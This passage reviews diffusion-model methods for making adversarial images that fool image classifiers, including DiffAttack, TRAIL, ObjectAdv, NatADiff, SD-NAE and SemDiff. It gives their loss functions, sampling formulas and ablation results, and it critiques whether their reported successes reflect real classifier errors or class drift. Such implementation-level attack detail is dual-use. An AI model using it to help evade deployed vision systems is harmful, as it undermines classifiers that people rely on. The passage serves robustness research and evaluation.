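These figures illustrate a mechanism and don't measure real attacks. A real victim classifier's gradient shrinks as its confidence in the target class grows, and a real image has hundreds of thousands of dimensions. The number of dimensions could matter a great deal, because the classifier's boundary may be very close in directions unrelated to what a person sees.

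### Robust and non-robust victims

Whether guidance changes visible content depends on what the victim's gradients contain. *GradCheck* (Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues, 2024) studied this with artificial images, each showing one of four sports balls on a white background. They trained an unconditional diffusion model and two classifiers with the same architecture. One classifier was trained only on clean images, while the "robust" one was also trained on images with the noise that occurs during sampling.

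They then guided the diffusion model towards a chosen ball and compared the guidance directions at successive steps. The directions stayed similar with the robust classifier, but with the non-robust one they were almost at right angles, as random directions in a high-dimensional space would be. Steps at right angles largely fail to build on one another. The robust classifier assigned 97% of its 64 final images to the requested class, while the non-robust one assigned only 16%. *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* (2025) reports the same contrast in gradient stability on photographs of faces.

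This explains why a non-robust victim has little influence early in sampling. Attacks on such victims still succeed so often because of the last steps, when the picture is nearly clean. An ordinary classifier's output can then change completely in response to pixel patterns too faint for a person to notice, and following the gradient produces these patterns. *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) shows theoretically that guidance from networks trained on clean images is more susceptible to such adversarial gradients than standard classifier guidance. This would account for the known failure of classifier guidance that attackers exploit, in which the score for a target class such as "banana" rises while the picture keeps its true class.

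The images from AdvDiff fit this account. Dai and colleagues, who attacked ordinary ImageNet classifiers, describe the changes as imperceptible. When they raised the guidance scale to 10, the images developed noisy textures, as one would expect from gradients with little recognisable content. Such low drift has a drawback, because an attack whose images differ from the unguided ones only by a faint pattern exploits much the same weakness as a norm-bounded attack on a generated photograph, rather than producing a natural scene that confuses the classifier.

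Guidance from a non-robust victim can still produce visible changes. When Vaeth and colleagues gave their non-robust classifier the estimated clean image and smoothed its gradients over time, its success rate rose from 16% to 86%. By FID, the pictures resembled real examples of the requested ball about as closely as those from the robust classifier. Smoothing alone had no effect on the success rate. Attacks that use clean estimates or average their gradients could therefore introduce more visible content than AdvDiff does. However, the test favoured such changes, because the generator had no intended class to counteract the guidance, which acted throughout sampling.

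Adversarial training, in which a classifier learns from attacked images, gives a clearer reason to expect visible changes. Zhang and colleagues sampled from the victim distribution alone, without a generator to supply content. Samples from an ordinary MNIST classifier were indistinct shapes, while those from an adversarially trained one were legible digits of the target class. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* likewise found that following a robust classifier's gradients produced less adversarial noise and images closer to the target class. Such gradients can therefore also change an image's actual class, for example by turning a 1 into a 7.

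Chen and colleagues saw a related effect on ImageNet. Against an adversarially trained classifier, AdvDiffuser's changes followed the shapes in the picture, while a PGD-based attack on the same classifier left fine-grained noise. Chen and colleagues take the shape-like changes as a sign of naturalness and report that the pictures kept their meaning, though these pictures had a source photograph and a mask to protect them.

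Their test on generated faces had neither. They requested female faces and counted a success whenever an adversarially trained gender classifier predicted "male". The caption calls the examples female faces, but the method ensures only that the generator received that label. If the victim's gradients added visible male features, some of the faces may have changed class along with the prediction. To separate real changes of class from classifier errors, one could run the same attack from the same starting noise against an ordinary and an adversarially trained victim, and ask people who do not know the intended labels what each picture shows.

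## Altering a given photograph: DiffAttack and its successors

An attacker who starts from a photograph of a burger already has an image of the intended class and only has to keep it looking like a burger. *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced DiffAttack, on which several later methods build. DiffAttack takes the photograph part of the way back to noise, changes the noisy version, and lets the diffusion model denoise the result. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) credits DiffAttack with the first use of a diffusion model to craft adversarial examples. It also lists attacks on face recognition that apply the same approach to inpainting and make-up transfer. An unrelated 2023 method, also called DiffAttack, targets defences that use a diffusion model to clean an image before classification.

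### From photograph to noise and back

Adding random noise to a photograph and then removing it produces a somewhat different picture. DDIM inversion avoids this randomness by running the deterministic DDIM sampler backwards, so that each step mixes the predicted noise back in at the next higher level:

$$x_{t+1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t+1}}\,\hat{x}_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t+1}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$$

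Ordinary denoising from the resulting latent approximately retraces the path and returns the photograph. An exact reversal would need the network's prediction for $x_{t+1}$, but the step has not yet computed that image, so inversion uses the prediction for $x_t$ instead.

Guidance causes a further mismatch, because DiffAttack inverts with a guidance scale of 0, at which the class name has no effect, but denoises with a scale of 2.5. Chen and colleagues correct for this with null-text inversion, a technique from Mokady and colleagues. In classifier-free guidance, the empty prompt enters the network as a list of numbers called the unconditional embedding. Null-text inversion tunes these numbers until guided denoising closely reproduces the photograph, without changing the network's weights or the class prompt.

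DiffAttack divides the path between noise and image into 20 steps and inverts only five of them. Diffusion models tend to settle the layout early in denoising and the fine detail late, so an attack that starts five steps from the end keeps most of the photograph's layout. Starting further back lets the attack change more but distorts the picture. With ten inverted steps and no other safeguards, the FID was 97.9. Inverting only five lowered it to 66.7, and adding the tuned embedding and a loss that preserves structure lowered it to 62.3. The unaltered photographs scored 57.8 on the same comparison.

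### DiffAttack's three losses

The inverted latent $x_t$ is the only thing DiffAttack changes during the attack itself. It does so in 30 rounds of optimisation, with a weighted sum of three losses. The attack loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} = -J(x', y; G), \qquad x' = \underbrace{\text{Denoise} \circ \cdots \circ \text{Denoise}}_{t}(x_t)$$

where $J$ is the cross-entropy loss, $y$ the photograph's label and $G$ a surrogate classifier. Minimising this loss makes the surrogate less confident of the correct label. Each round denoises the latent completely, gives the finished picture to the surrogate, and traces the gradient back through all five steps. AdvDiff skips this computation when it adjusts its starting noise. DiffAttack can afford it because there are so few steps, and the surrogate therefore never has to classify a half-finished image.

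The denoising steps favour smoother changes because they remove much of the kind of fine-grained noise that pixel attacks add. DiffAttack sets no limit on how much a pixel may change. In an example from the paper, its largest change to a colour value was 0.84 of the full range, compared with 0.063 for the norm-bounded attacks shown beside it, but DiffAttack's change was harder to see.

The second loss acts on Stable Diffusion's cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the picture. As Chen and colleagues set out in the journal version of the paper, these layers combine features $\phi(x_t)$ of the latent with embeddings $\psi(C)$ of the prompt $C$:

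$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(\phi(x_t)W_Q)\,(\psi(C)W_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are learned matrices and $d$ is the length of the vectors being compared. For each word of the prompt, $A$ contains a map of how strongly each position in the image responds to that word. The map for "burger" is normally brightest on the burger. DiffAttack uses the class name as the prompt, averages the maps over the denoising steps, and minimises the variance of the result:

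$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{transfer}} = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathrm{Average}(\mathrm{Cross}(x_t, t, C))\big)$$

The variance is zero when every position responds equally, so minimizing this loss breaks the link between the class name and the object's location. Chen and colleagues reason that a model that can locate a burger can, in effect, also recognize one. If so, a change that disrupts recognition in both Stable Diffusion and the surrogate should be more likely to disrupt it in an unknown classifier.

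Scattering the attention maps could also make the original label wrong. If the maps really reflect what the picture shows, one way to scatter them is to make the burger look less like a burger. Evenly spread attention is also an imperfect sign of confusion, because a burger that fills the frame could produce a fairly even map.

The third loss protects the photograph's structure. Self-attention layers compare each position in the image with every other position, and their maps record which parts of the picture resemble one another. DiffAttack keeps an unaltered copy of the inverted latent and penalises any difference between the two sets of maps:

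$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{structure}} = \|S_t - S_{t(\text{fix})}\|_2^2$$

This preserves outlines, pose and the arrangement of objects. It does much less to preserve the class, because self-attention depends mainly on structure and only slightly on appearance. ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds, dogs of many breeds could sit in the same pose, and repainting one breed's coat as another's might hardly change the maps.

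The complete objective is $\alpha\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} + \beta\mathcal{L}_{\text{transfer}} + \gamma\mathcal{L}_{\text{structure}}$, with $\alpha = 10$, $\beta = 10{,}000$ and $\gamma = 100$. The losses are on different numerical scales, so the weights do not rank them by importance.

### How much the parts contribute

Chen and colleagues removed parts of the method to measure how each affected classifiers other than the surrogate. Adding the class prompt lowered those classifiers' average accuracy from 70.0% to 66.5%, and adding the cross-attention loss lowered it further to 65.4%. That last improvement of about one percentage point, measured with a single surrogate, is weak evidence that deceiving Stable Diffusion helps to deceive other models.

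The structural safeguards, which keep the picture close to the photograph, had a much larger effect in the opposite direction. In a test with another surrogate, removing them lowered average accuracy from 38.2% to 25.5% and raised FID from 63.9 to 96.2. An attacker who cares only about the success rate therefore has a strong reason to weaken the safeguards.

Chen and colleagues tried and rejected three variations, including two that changed the text prompt. In one, they replaced the name of the surrogate's most likely class with that of the second most likely, then adjusted the text embedding and left the latent alone. The resulting images fooled the surrogate about as often but transferred poorly. Chen and colleagues suggest that text acts on the picture at too high a level to control local detail. In the other, they used the names of the surrogate's five most likely classes as the prompt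 and pushed the picture from the first towards the other four. This also reduced transfer, probably because it restricted the wrong classes the attack could target.

The remaining variation used the cross-attention map as a mask to confine the changes to the object. It preserved details such as the lettering on a hot-air balloon, but transfer dropped substantially. Chen and colleagues infer that classifiers also rely on the background. If so, part of DiffAttack's success comes from altering the surroundings, which would lessen the concern about class drift because a balloon is still a balloon when the sky behind it changes.

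DiffAttack tried the mask because its method badly distorts some photographs, but in practice it handles those photographs by inverting them less deeply. This works only if someone notices the distortion, because none of the three losses measures whether a person would still recognise the object.

### Searching over content and retraining the generator

ACA, from *Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack* (2023), can change more of what is in the picture. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes ACA as optimising the latent on the natural-image manifold, roughly the set of latents that decode to plausible pictures. In that paper's comparison, ACA inserted an extra aircraft into one photograph and redrew the scenes around a van, a tank and a motorcyclist.

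An altered image can differ greatly from its source without changing class. For example, a photograph of an aircraft still belongs to the class "aircraft" if a second aircraft appears in it. But restricting the search to natural images does not guarantee that the class is preserved, because an alteration could turn a burger into a banana and still produce a natural image.

APA (adversary preferences alignment) treats likeness to the photograph and success against the classifier as two conflicting preferences and optimises them in separate stages. It first tunes the generator to reproduce the photograph, then changes the latent or the prompt embedding to mislead a surrogate classifier. Chen, Cheng and colleagues note that APA combines gradients from several diffusion steps. They found that its images kept the layout but had visible flaws, including a distorted brick wall and scribble-like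 patterns on a racetrack. Such flaws make a picture less natural but don't change the class of the object it shows.

Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TRAIL*, change the diffusion network itself. They argue that a network trained only on ordinary images does not produce the right distribution for an attack, which should combine natural content with features that mislead classifiers. For each photograph $x$, TRAIL therefore updates the network's weights $\theta$:

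$$\min_\theta\; \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\mathrm{DM}(x), y) + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{dis}}(\mathrm{DM}(x), x)$$

$\mathrm{DM}(x)$ is the picture the diffusion model produces from $x$. The adversarial loss is the negative cross-entropy for the correct label (the published formula omits the minus sign, evidently by mistake), and the distance loss penalises pixel differences from the photograph. To save memory, each update picks a random denoising step, estimates the clean image directly from it, and backpropagates through that single prediction. The adapted network then generates the final picture, with further guidance from the same two losses.

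TRAIL's fine-tuning includes an attack loss, unlike that of Zhang, Zhang and Wischik. This removes a safeguard present in DiffAttack, whose network is trained to produce natural images independently of the surrogate. Because TRAIL trains the network to make images that mislead the surrogate, only the distance loss and whatever remains of the network's original training keep the image natural and close to the given photograph.

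TRAIL also does without inversion. It adds random noise up to a chosen level $t^*$, so the result would differ from the photograph even without an attack. Xue and colleagues give a bound on the difference. Let $z$ be the photograph's latent, $d_z$ the number of values in it, $\sigma^2(t^*)$ the variance of the noise, and $C$ an upper limit on the squared size of the network's rescaled noise predictions. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the denoised latent $z_0(t^*)$ satisfies

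$$\|z - z_0(t^*)\|_2^2 \leq \sigma^2(t^*)\Big(C\sigma^2(t^*) + d_z + 2\sqrt{-d_z\log\delta} - 2\log\delta\Big)$$

They conclude that more noise takes the picture further from the photograph, but the formula proves only that the permitted distance grows. The formula also measures distance between latents, and a small change there could still move the picture from one class to a very similar one.

Their argument about transfer suggests, though they do not discuss it, that the images that transfer best may also be the ones most at risk of class drift. A norm-bounded attack limits the size of the change but not its content, so it tends to exploit peculiarities of the surrogate. The resulting image fools another classifier only if that classifier shares those peculiarities. A diffusion model should instead tend to make changes composed of robust features, which many classifiers use. But people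 probably also use the features that many accurate classifiers use, so changing them may change the class a person sees. Chen, Cheng and colleagues similarly write that optimising for transfer introduces visual content from the target class.

### Changing only the object

*ObjectAdv* (Zhao, Liang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) addresses visible distortion. It cites a suspicion from Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues that diffusion attacks transfer well mainly because they distort the picture. ObjectAdv attacks the object and leaves the background alone, the reverse of what AdvDiffuser's mask does.

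After inversion, ObjectAdv runs the early denoising steps without an attack, using the true class as the prompt, to recover the layout and the object's shape. It attacks only in the later steps. To locate the object, it builds a mask from the cross-attention maps for the words in the class name, including every position where the normalised response to any of these words exceeds 0.5. Outside the mask, it restores the photograph's own latent values and attention maps. An additional loss reduces visible seams by comparing the attacked and original self-attention maps around the mask's edge, after a Fourier transform and a low-pass filter.

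The background therefore stays close to the photograph, but every deliberate change falls on the part of the picture that determines its class. ObjectAdv also changes the prompt when the attack begins. Zhao and colleagues describe the new prompt in two incompatible ways. In one passage it is a synonym for the true class, found with ChatGPT-4, while in others it names a wrong class that the image should move towards.

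A synonym still describes the object in the photograph, but the name of another class directs the generator to add that class's features, which can make the original label wrong. In the paper's example, a photograph of a lorikeet, using "cockatoo" as the prompt throughout the earlier denoising stage deformed the bird. The correct prompt preserved image quality but made the attack fail. The prompt switch is a compromise between the two.

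A further loss lowers the correlation between the object's cross-attention maps in the photograph and in the attacked image:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{corr}} = \rho\big(\mathrm{Average}(A^{ca}),\, \mathrm{Average}(A^{ca*})\big)$$

Here $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation, $A^{ca}$ comes from the photograph and $A^{ca*}$ comes from the attacked image. This term has much the same purpose as the variance term in DiffAttack. Zhao and colleagues say that aligning the image with the erroneous prompt will force its content far from the true category, which would itself be class drift. ObjectAdv retains a self-attention loss to preserve the object's structure, but lorikeets and cockatoos are both parrots, so a bird can keep much of its outline while its colours and markings change.

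### Queries instead of gradients

These methods all need gradients from the victim classifier or a surrogate, but the method of Chen, Cheng and colleagues needs only the victim's class probabilities. The attacker submits candidate images and uses the changes in the probabilities to decide how to alter the picture next.

The preparation follows DiffAttack, with five of 20 steps inverted and a tuned unconditional embedding. The method then runs one round of attack on the inverted latent and another after each denoising step. In each round, it tries small changes to the latent and compares the victim's responses to find changes that favour the most likely wrong class, then applies a change of limited size. As in AdvDiffuser, the size limit applies to each round separately and not to the finished picture. Each round uses 60 queries, for a maximum of 360 per image.

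With feedback from the victim classifier, the attacker no longer has to rely on an attack transferring from a surrogate that may make different mistakes. The feedback also steers the image toward the class the victim currently ranks second, as in VENOM when the attacker names no target.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues add two alternative ways of changing the text condition. *Adaptive-target guidance* keeps the original class name as one prompt, with a guidance scale of 2.5, and adds guidance towards the name of the class the victim ranks second, with a scale of 1.5 or 2.5. They warn that large scales can introduce features of the competing class. *Target-search guidance* names no other class and instead searches for a small change to the embedding of the original class name that makes the victim more likely to err. This search requires up to 61 extra queries per step. FID rose by 2.1 to 9.3 points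 with adaptive-target guidance and by at most 0.7 with target-search guidance.

One of their experiments, which applied adaptive-target guidance at a scale of 1.5 without attacking the latent, gives indirect evidence about drift. Two standard classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B, still labelled 85.2% and 88.8% of the pictures correctly, compared with 92.7% and 93.7% of the original photographs. If this guidance often turned objects into members of the competing class, accuracy should have fallen further. The experiment did not test the higher scale, or guidance combined with changes to the latent that push in the same direction.

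### What the source photograph guarantees

When an attack starts from a photograph, the dataset's label already identifies what the picture shows, unless the label is wrong. The unaltered photographs also provide a baseline error rate, which averaged 10.6% across the eleven classifiers in DiffAttack's main tests. A stricter control would invert and denoise each photograph without attacking it, because reconstruction alone may change some predictions. Images synthesised from noise, such as NatADiff's, have no original to compare with.

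DiffAttack and its successors drop the small pixel limit of norm-bounded attacks, so the photograph's label may not apply to the finished picture. DiffAttack instead preserves the layout, ObjectAdv preserves the background, and TRAIL preserves average pixel values. An object can change class while any one of these stays nearly the same, as when a bird keeps its pose but acquires another species' markings. It can also keep its class when much of the picture changes, as when ACA adds an extra aircraft.

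Establishing the true class therefore requires viewers to judge the altered picture on its own. Measuring its similarity to the original photograph does not establish the class. Showing people the two side by side doesn't either, because it tests whether they look alike and may suggest the original label.

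## Changing what the image shows: mixed classes, prompts and attributes

Visible content in a photograph, such as snowbanks beside a school bus, can mislead a classifier. Guidance from an ordinary classifier rarely produces such errors because it tends to add a faint pattern to an otherwise unchanged picture. NatADiff, SD-NAE and SemDiff instead change the visible content. NatADiff prompts the generator for two classes at once, SD-NAE alters the generator's internal code for the class name, and SemDiff adjusts attributes such as the shape of a person's jaw. The resulting errors could be closer to those a classifier makes in ordinary use, but a visible change, unlike a faint pattern, can also alter the true class.

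### NatADiff: guidance towards two classes

Collins and colleagues took real photographs from ImageNet-A and mapped where changes to each one would make ResNet-50 more confident in its wrong label. For the bus mistaken for a snowplough, the map highlighted the bus and the snowbanks; for the snail mistaken for a cockroach, the snail and its shadow; and for a power switch mistaken for a pay phone, the switch. They infer that the classifier associates dark ovals with cockroaches and upright boxes with pay phones. Separately trained classifiers may well learn the same shortcuts, which would explain why the same photograph often fools several of them.

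NatADiff adds such cues deliberately. One of the paper's figures compares it with six other attacks on a burger, with "banana" as its wrong label. Some of the others, such as DiffAttack, can only rework an existing picture, whereas NatADiff generates a new burger from noise with two prompts, "burger" and "banana and burger". At each step the noise predictor runs with each prompt and once without any. For intended label $y$ and wrong label $y_a$, the sampler then uses the combined prediction

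$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, \varnothing) + (1-\mu)\,\omega\, v_y + \mu\,\rho\, v_{y \cap y_a} - s\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;g$$

$$v_y = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, y) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, \varnothing), \qquad v_{y \cap y_a} = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, y \cap y_a) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, \varnothing)$$

The first two terms are classifier-free guidance towards "burger", and $v_{y \cap y_a}$ is the corresponding change for "banana and burger". The scales $\omega$ and $\rho$ are both 7.5. Increasing the mixing weight $\mu$ shifts guidance from the plain prompt to the mixed one. Collins and colleagues set $\mu$ to 0.2, which gives "burger" a weight of 6 and "banana and burger" a weight of 1.5. The last term adds the surrogate classifier's gradient $g$ towards "banana", scaled by $s$. At $\mu = 0$ the mixed prompt has no effect, and the guidance is of the same type as AdvDiff's.

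Unlike AdvDiff's guidance step, this formula doesn't come from Bayes' rule. Collins and colleagues reason that if $v_y$ points towards burgers, $v_{y \cap y_a}$ should point towards where the two classes meet. But no object is both a burger and a banana, and a text-to-image model can satisfy the mixed prompt by drawing one of each.

The mixed prompt affects sampling from the first step, so it can influence the image's layout. Guidance from the classifier's gradient starts after the first 30% of sampling, much earlier than in AdvDiff's ImageNet experiments.

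**Averaging over transformed copies.** To keep the gradient from producing faint patterns, NatADiff passes the classifier several transformed copies of the clean estimate $\hat{x}_0$ and averages the scores:

$$g = \frac{G}{\|G\|_2}, \qquad G = \nabla_{x_t} \log \sigma_{y_a}\!\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} h(\mathcal{T}_k(\hat{x}_0))\right)$$

Here $\mathcal{T}_k$ is one of $K$ transformations, $h$ returns the classifier's raw class scores, and $\sigma_{y_a}$ converts them into a probability for the wrong label. Rotating, cropping or shifting an image disrupts many norm-bounded attacks because their patterns depend on the exact position of each pixel. The gradients that would create these patterns differ between transformed copies and largely cancel out, whereas a visible banana remains recognizable in every copy. When Collins and colleagues removed the transformations, the attack worked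 slightly better on the surrogate, ResNet-50, but average success on eight other classifiers fell from 52% to 42%.

Dividing by $\|G\|_2$ means that NatADiff's gradient always has length 1, even when the classifier is already confident of "banana", so only the noise schedule reduces the push. The push can therefore continue at full strength after the classifier's prediction has changed, like the constant gradient in the two-class example, where real mistakes peaked and then declined. The push is also large, as Collins and colleagues start with $s = 50$ for ResNet-50. For comparison, the latent has 16,384 values at Stable Diffusion 1.5's standard resolution, so typical noise has a length of about 128.

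**Repeated re-noising.** Guidance this strong can move the sample away from anything that looks like a picture. NatADiff counters this with *time-travel sampling*. After a denoising step from $x_t$ to $x_{t-1}$, the sampler adds noise to return to the earlier level and takes the step again:

$$x_t = a\,x_{t-1} + \sqrt{1-a^2}\;\varepsilon, \qquad a = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t / \bar\alpha_{t-1}}$$

NatADiff makes five passes at each step between noise levels 800 and 500 out of 1,000, when the image is still mostly noise. The network can repair damage on each pass, but the guidance also acts again. Comparing images with and without the attack requires reusing the noise drawn for these extra passes as well as the starting noise, because the starting noise alone no longer determines the result.

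If the classifier still does not give the finished picture the wrong label, NatADiff repeats the process with a larger $s$, up to five attempts in all. The pictures that the classifier most easily recognises as burgers therefore get the strongest push towards "banana".

**Choosing a similar class.** When the attacker has no particular wrong label in mind, NatADiff selects one with the text encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. The encoder turns each class name into a vector $C(y)$, and NatADiff takes the class whose vector points most nearly in the same direction:

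$$y_a = \arg\max_{c \neq y} \frac{C(y)\cdot C(c)}{\|C(y)\|\,\|C(c)\|}$$

Collins and colleagues expect a similar class to be easier to blend in. They acknowledge that on ImageNet this can produce subtle errors, such as mistaking one dog breed for another. The true class is also hardest to establish for such pairs, because an animal with traits of two breeds may not clearly belong to either. Another problem is that the method compares class names rather than images. ImageNet has one class for cranes that are birds and another for cranes that lift loads, and if the encoder receives only the word "crane", it will treat the two as identical. A prompt with only that word could also lead the generator to draw the wrong crane before any attack began.

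### What happens as the mixing weight rises

Collins and colleagues varied $\mu$ from 0 to 0.5, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and randomly chosen wrong labels. The table gives the attack success rate on ResNet-50, the average success rate on the eight other classifiers, and the FID against ordinary ImageNet photographs.

| Mixing weight $\mu$ | Success on ResNet-50 | Average success on eight others | FID |
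|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.2% | 46.7% | 67.7 |
| 0.1 | 95.4% | 48.2% | 63.6 |
| 0.2 | 96.9% | 51.8% | 66.5 |
| 0.3 | 97.4% | 55.4% | 63.8 |
| 0.4 | 98.5% | 60.9% | 63.4 |
| 0.5 | 98.5% | 65.9% | 61.7 |

The images show that 0.5 is not the best setting, even though it scores best on these numbers. At large values, Collins and colleagues found "dual class" images, which contain both objects, and "flipped class" images, in which the wrong class has entirely replaced the intended one, even though both prompts still name the intended class. Success on other classifiers rose and FID improved as the images drifted, so an experimenter relying on those two measures alone would have missed the problem.

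Collins and colleagues chose 0.2 because they saw no dual or flipped images at that value. It also gave the lowest FID against ImageNet-A. In their user study at the same setting, however, participants reported the wrong class in 7% of cases. Any single value is a compromise, because the value at which the images changed varied between pairs of classes.

In the table, raising the mixed prompt's setting from 0 to 0.2 increased average success on the other classifiers by about five percentage points. Higher settings, which Collins and colleagues rejected, added another 14 points, but nobody has measured in how many of those extra successes the second class actually appears in the picture.

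### SD-NAE: altering the word for the class

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SD-NAE*, use a prompt that names only one class, such as "A high-quality image of a cat". Stable Diffusion converts each word or word fragment (a *token*) into a list of numbers, its embedding, before a text encoder $E$ combines them. SD-NAE changes only the embedding of "cat", $e_k$, and leaves the starting noise $z$, the other words and every network as they were:

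$$\min_{\hat{e}_k}\; L\big(f(\mathcal{G}(z;\, e_{\text{text}})),\, y_a\big) + \lambda R(\hat{e}_k, e_k), \qquad e_{\text{text}} = E(e_0, \ldots, \hat{e}_k, \ldots, e_{K-1})$$

The first term is small when the victim classifier $f$ mislabels the generated picture. The second penalises distance $R$ from the original embedding. SD-NAE repeatedly generates a complete picture, classifies it with $f$, backpropagates the gradient through all the sampling steps to the embedding, and updates the embedding. Because the embedding affects the entire picture, the results differ from their starting images in colour, background, viewing angle and style.

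The distance penalty is meant to keep the image in its original class, but Lin and colleagues say that its weight $\lambda$ can often be set to zero when the search is short. They ran 20 steps with a learning rate of 0.001, so each number in the embedding could move by only about 0.02. To show that small moves are safe, they shifted embeddings in a random direction and found that the picture kept its class while the shift was small. This is weak support because SD-NAE follows a gradient towards the wrong label, and moving the same distance in that direction could change the picture far more. Similarly, classifiers usually tolerate a little random noise but fail on an equally small change chosen by gradient.

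In the first version of *SD-NAE*, Lin and colleagues drew 100 random ImageNet classes, generated 100 ordinary images of each, and discarded every class on which ResNet-50 scored below 90%. Only 25 classes remained. In each of the other 75, ResNet-50 did not give the intended label to more than a tenth of the images, even without an attack, either because the small generator drew them badly or because the classifier misread them. From the 25, the researchers picked ten classes that they found unambiguous, including broccoli, forklift and jellyfish, and prepared 20 starting images of each that ResNet-50 labelled correctly.

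The search produced an error for 87 of these 200 images, or 43.5%. Lin and colleagues counted a success only if they judged that the picture still showed the requested class. They note that a picture that no longer shows broccoli could still expose an error if the classifier's answer does not match what the picture now shows. Changing the whole text embedding instead succeeded in 20% of cases, and changing the starting noise in 10%. Lin and colleagues suspect that changes to the full text embedding are spread over words and padding that have little to do with the object.

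Starting from correctly classified pictures rules out existing errors but not errors that any small change would have caused, and each search had 20 chances to find one. A matching control would be to move the embedding at random, by the same distance and for the same number of steps, and count the resulting errors. Lin and colleagues concede that some of their images were "absurd and far from natural", so not every success would be a valid test failure.

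*Boosting Imperceptibility of Stable Diffusion-based Adversarial Examples Generation with Momentum* (2024) also searches over the embedding of the class word and adds momentum, which carries part of each update into the next.

### SemDiff: moving along attributes

*SemDiff* (Zeyu Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) criticises AdvDiff (Xuelong Dai and colleagues) and AdvDiffuser for working on the noisy image. It argues that images from the early sampling steps are too noisy to give useful gradients, so both methods act mainly in the later steps and can alter only local detail, which leaves visible but meaningless patterns.

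SemDiff works inside the noise predictor, a U-Net that compresses its input through a series of layers to a small block of features and then expands it again. These middle features are often called the *h-space*. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) cites Kwon and colleagues' finding that the space is homogeneous, linear, robust and consistent across denoising steps. Roughly, the same change to these features makes any face smile, doubling the change makes it smile more, and the change works throughout sampling.

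For each task, SemDiff learns a set of attributes that people can name and that affect the classifier. For a classifier that predicts gender from a face, these include bushy eyebrows and a strong jawline. In its simplest form, with $h$ for the middle features and $d_i$ for the direction of attribute $i$, such a change is

$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \sum_i w_i\, d_i$$

SemDiff searches for weights $w_i$ that fool the classifier and penalizes large ones. A negative weight gives the opposite change, such as thinner eyebrows. Zeyu Dai and colleagues found that changing only one attribute required a large weight and often altered the face too much, so they change several attributes slightly.

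Several small weights can add up to a large change. If four attributes each contribute a quarter of what the classifier needs, they might also each contribute a quarter of what a person needs to see a different class. This is more likely because the attributes are chosen for their effect on the class, and people also use eyebrows and jawlines to judge whether a face is male or female. *SemDiff* defines its target with an oracle, as the GAN work did, but its penalty on the weights only limits the change and cannot test whether the true class has stayed the same.

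The method does have an advantage for testing, because it starts from a picture that the same generator made from random noise. Every attacked image therefore has an unattacked counterpart, and the weights describe the difference between them in words. An engineer could learn that a classifier relies too heavily on eyebrows, which a faint pattern would not reveal. *Semantic Adversarial Attacks via Diffusion Models* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2023) had already used diffusion models to change semantic attributes of existing images, but Zeyu Dai and colleagues claim to be the first to use the h-space to create unrestricted examples.

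### When the picture contains both classes

The oracle in the definitions of Collins and colleagues returns exactly one class for every image, but a picture of a burger with a banana beside it has two defensible labels. Let $S(x)$ be the set of labels that a careful viewer would accept for image $x$. The classifier is wrong only if $f(x) \notin S(x)$, but the attack success rate counts every image for which $f(x) \neq y$. If $y$ is "burger", the output "banana" therefore counts as a success even though the picture contains a banana. Under a rule that the label must describe the largest object, "banana" would be wrong for a small banana beside a large burger, but the classifier may still have recognised both objects and chosen the wrong one.

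The photographs that inspired NatADiff are different. The picture of the school bus contains snow but no snowplough, so "snowplough" is plainly an error. Collins and colleagues treat misleading context and features of the wrong class as the same thing, and their mixed prompt names the wrong object. A prompt such as "school bus beside snowbanks" would reproduce the original error more faithfully, because it adds the snow without the snowplough. Blends, such as a burger in a curved yellow bun, fall between these cases, and viewers might reasonably disagree about their class.

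Evidence that NatADiff's images lie between two classes does not settle which case they belong to. For 12 pairs of classes, Collins and colleagues plotted ResNet-50's internal features for their generated images and for real photographs of both classes. The generated images clustered between the two groups of photographs, which they take as support for guiding images towards a class boundary. But an image of a burger beside a banana might well fall between the groups too, and the features come from the classifier that the attack was built to mislead.

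High transfer is equally ambiguous. It could mean that many classifiers share a shortcut, or that they all detect a banana because the image contains one. A test of prompt wordings illustrates this. Collins and colleagues generated 150 images with each of eight templates, some of which, such as "banana next to burger", specify two separate objects. Average success ranged only from 54.7% to 62.4%, so the attack worked about as well when the prompt specified a second object as when it allowed a blend, though the wording has a limited effect at $\mu = 0.2$.

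A direct control would use the mixed prompt with the classifier's gradient switched off. The closest test used a low guidance scale, $s = 20$, with 50 images per surrogate. With gradients from ResNet-50, 38% of the images fooled ResNet-50, and an average of 33% fooled the eight classifiers that supplied no gradient. With ViT-H, a larger and more accurate classifier, as the surrogate, the figures were 30% and about 29%. The samples are small, so the conclusion is rough, but under weak guidance the images apparently fooled the surrogate little or no more often than the other classifiers. Many of these "successes" probably come from the generator or the mixed prompt, and would occur even with a classifier that correctly labels what the image shows.

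SD-NAE and SemDiff are less exposed to this problem because neither method calls for a second object. Their images are more likely to shift from one class towards another, and Lin and colleagues tried to exclude such images by inspecting the pictures. *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025), which compares SD-NAE with AdvDiff and VENOM, automates the check by measuring how similar each attacked image is to an exemplar image. This could detect that a burger has vanished, but an image of a burger with an added banana may still be very similar to the exemplar.

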